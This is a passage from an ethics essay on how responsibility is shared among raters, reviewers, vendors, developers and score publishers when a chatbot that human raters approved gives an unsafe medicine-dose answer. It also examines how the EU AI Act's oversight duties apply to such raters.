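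The last part separates laundering from honest delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without angering its supporters. She appoints a committee she knows will abolish it, then says the committee decided. In a second version, she can again predict the result, but she appoints the committee because she believes in democratic decisions. She has nothing to hide in this case and needs to explain only why she set up a committee.

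Suppose the developer first tried pharmacists, disliked how many answers they failed, and replaced them with generalists. If it then announced that "human reviewers found 96% of answers safe", it would be laundering its agency. If it instead hired generalists to save money and said so next to the score, it would have made a bad decision but accounted for it. A developer that never thought about expertise is harder to classify. It was negligent, and it would start laundering its agency if it answered the family's questions by pointing to the reviewers.

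A developer that says its raters decide what is safe has usually written the question, chosen the raters and set the time limit. Coyne sees a risk of "responsibility laundering" when a company misdescribes its raters' role like this. Uber's former chief executive made a similar claim about the company's higher fares at busy times: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues reply that Uber designed the system that defined those busy periods and used them to get drivers onto the road.

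### Should responsibility follow authority?

These ideas suggest an argument for clearing raters of responsibility for what happens after they submit a judgement:

1. Responsibility for an outcome should follow authority over it.
2. Other people can overrule most raters, who can't see how anyone uses their labels.
3. So responsibility for outcomes rests with those who design and use the evaluation.

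The first premise is too simple. A pharmacist who advises the developer may have no power over the release, but if she carelessly tells it a dose is safe, she shares responsibility for what follows. People also remain responsible for some things they do under orders. A better premise would be that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how far she could have foreseen and changed it. Designers would still bear much of the responsibility, because they see the whole process and can alter any part of it.

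The second premise is broadly true but needs qualifying. Katya, who wrote criteria for a Mercor project, didn't know who the client was, and the annotators in Buenos Aires could ask the client what it meant but couldn't tell it that it was wrong. These are interviews, however, and don't show what is true of most raters. People who can overrule a rater also don't always do so. In 2022 most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT had a single rater, so her choice usually stood. Not knowing how a label will be used only partly excuses a rater, because an answer about a child's medicine could obviously hurt someone.

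Even with both premises repaired, the argument shows only that the designers and users of an evaluation bear the main responsibility for its results, not that raters bear none. More than one person can be responsible for the same outcome, just as two people who push a car off a cliff are each to blame for wrecking it.

The comparison with professionals who sign off on work is one reason to hold raters partly responsible. An engineer who signs a drawing tells others that they can rely on it, and she has to answer for it if she never checked the loads. A pharmacist who rates a chatbot's answer about a dose as safe does something similar. She has the relevant knowledge, knows that others will rely on her rating, and should refuse to give one if four minutes isn't enough to check the dose. She is responsible for the claim that the dose is safe on the information she saw, but not for a decision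 to release the chatbot when 4% of its answers are known to be unsafe.

The generalist has no such expertise to vouch for, so asking her to sign the same form would make her easier to blame without making her a professional.

A rater who approves a batch without reading it, or pastes in a chatbot's verdict, is responsible for the resulting errors because she knows what she is doing and could do otherwise. Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk captain may be unable to steer by the time he hits the rocks, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. In the same way, a rater who got medical work by pretending to be a pharmacist is responsible for errors she had no means of spotting. A rater's fault does not excuse the developer. If a company offers a bonus for finishing 200 tasks in a day, carelessness is a foreseeable result, and the company shares the blame.

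### Does more authority for raters spread responsibility?

Coyne thinks responsibility depends, at least to some degree, on the raters' role. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, the developer remains responsible. If they supply evidence or have authority of their own, the developer has some grounds for not interfering and can say it had good reason to trust them. He adds that it may be better to keep responsibility squarely with developers, if only so that somebody is responsible when a model does harm.

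Deferring to good experts changes what a developer has to justify. If three pharmacists had checked a drug dose independently and with enough time, it would be unreasonable to ask why the developer's programmers didn't overrule them. A developer that gave the question to generalists can't defend itself by saying it trusted experts. Even a developer that used pharmacists would still have to explain why it chose them, what it asked them and what it did with their answers, because it remains responsible for how it delegated the decision.

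Responsibility becomes diffuse when a representative group makes the decision. If 100 randomly chosen people vote 60 to 40 to let a chatbot discuss medicine doses and a child comes to harm, no single vote decided the outcome and no voter has a continuing duty to the family. This is the problem of many hands again, and secret votes would make it worse. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to explain and defend the group's decision. It could then give raters real authority, and the family would still have someone to question.

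### Who should have done what

In the dosage case, each party's duties should match what it knew and could change:

| | Before the release | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Read the answer, judge honestly and say if she lacks the knowledge | Explain what she checked and what she assumed |
| Reviewer | Judge a sample before seeing the labels, and act on raters' notes | Explain why the batch passed, and recheck similar answers |
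| Vendor | Match raters to subjects, pay for "can't judge" answers, and warn the client if the time limit is too short | Hand over the records and identify other work with the same fault |
| Developer | Decide what expertise and time the questions need, read the failed answers, and set a defensible rule for release | Correct the chatbot, explain the decision to the family and compensate them |
| Publisher of the score | Find out and state who the raters were, how long they had and what the score covers | Correct or withdraw the score and tell the people who relied on it |

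On these facts, the generalist should have to explain her approval, but it would be unfair to blame her for the child's illness. She judged honestly, she couldn't skip the question, and somebody else had decided that four minutes from a non-specialist was enough. The developer bears most of the blame, because it could easily have found out that the test didn't work. The vendor shares the blame if it knew that its raters couldn't judge doses and sold their judgements anyway. The reviewer is less to blame if she was another generalist with even less time and the label "safe" was already on her screen, because her approval was then close to a formality.

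Small changes to the story would shift the blame. If the generalist had written "I don't know about medicines" in a comment box, anyone whose job was to read the comments would deserve more of the blame and she would deserve less. If she had ignored a paid "can't judge" button because she wanted to finish early, she would deserve some blame. If the vendor had warned the developer in writing about the time limit, the developer would have almost no excuse. And if the website had added "checked by medical experts" to the score without asking, it would have misled parents in a way that neither the rater nor the vendor could have prevented.

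### What the law requires

Legal liability doesn't always follow moral blame. In Hart's story, the captain gets drunk but his employer pays. Under strict liability, an injured person can claim without proving fault, which could help the family even if no individual met the conditions for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on legal changes alone, because paying compensation doesn't make anybody explain what went wrong or take more care next time. Whether a vendor has to pay for a rater's mistake may also depend on whether she is its employee or a contractor.

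The EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying what a person who checks an AI system needs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much, and disregard its output or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The generalist would have failed on all of these counts, because she didn't know the subject, had no training in it and couldn't stop anything.

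But these articles don't cover her. They concern people who oversee a high-risk system once it is in use. She rated a general chatbot before its release, and such chatbots don't normally count as high-risk. The duties also don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A rater could come under the articles if her rating served as the oversight. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and has a recruiter approve or reject each ranking before anyone acts on it. The recruiter is both judging the model's output and overseeing the system, so the employer would have to make sure that she was competent and had the authority to reject a ranking.

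The Act places these duties on the companies, not the overseer. If an overseer is incompetent, the organisation that appointed her has broken the rule. A developer could adopt the same principle for raters without waiting for a law, by making whoever assigns a medical question responsible for finding someone who can answer it.

The 2026 rules in California and Illinois are for AI auditors, and labelling answers for a developer or its vendor doesn't make a rater an auditor. An auditor examines a developer's systems or claims from outside, whereas a rater produces some of the material that the auditor examines. An auditing firm might hire its own raters to repeat part of a test, and it would then be responsible to its client for choosing raters who could do the work.
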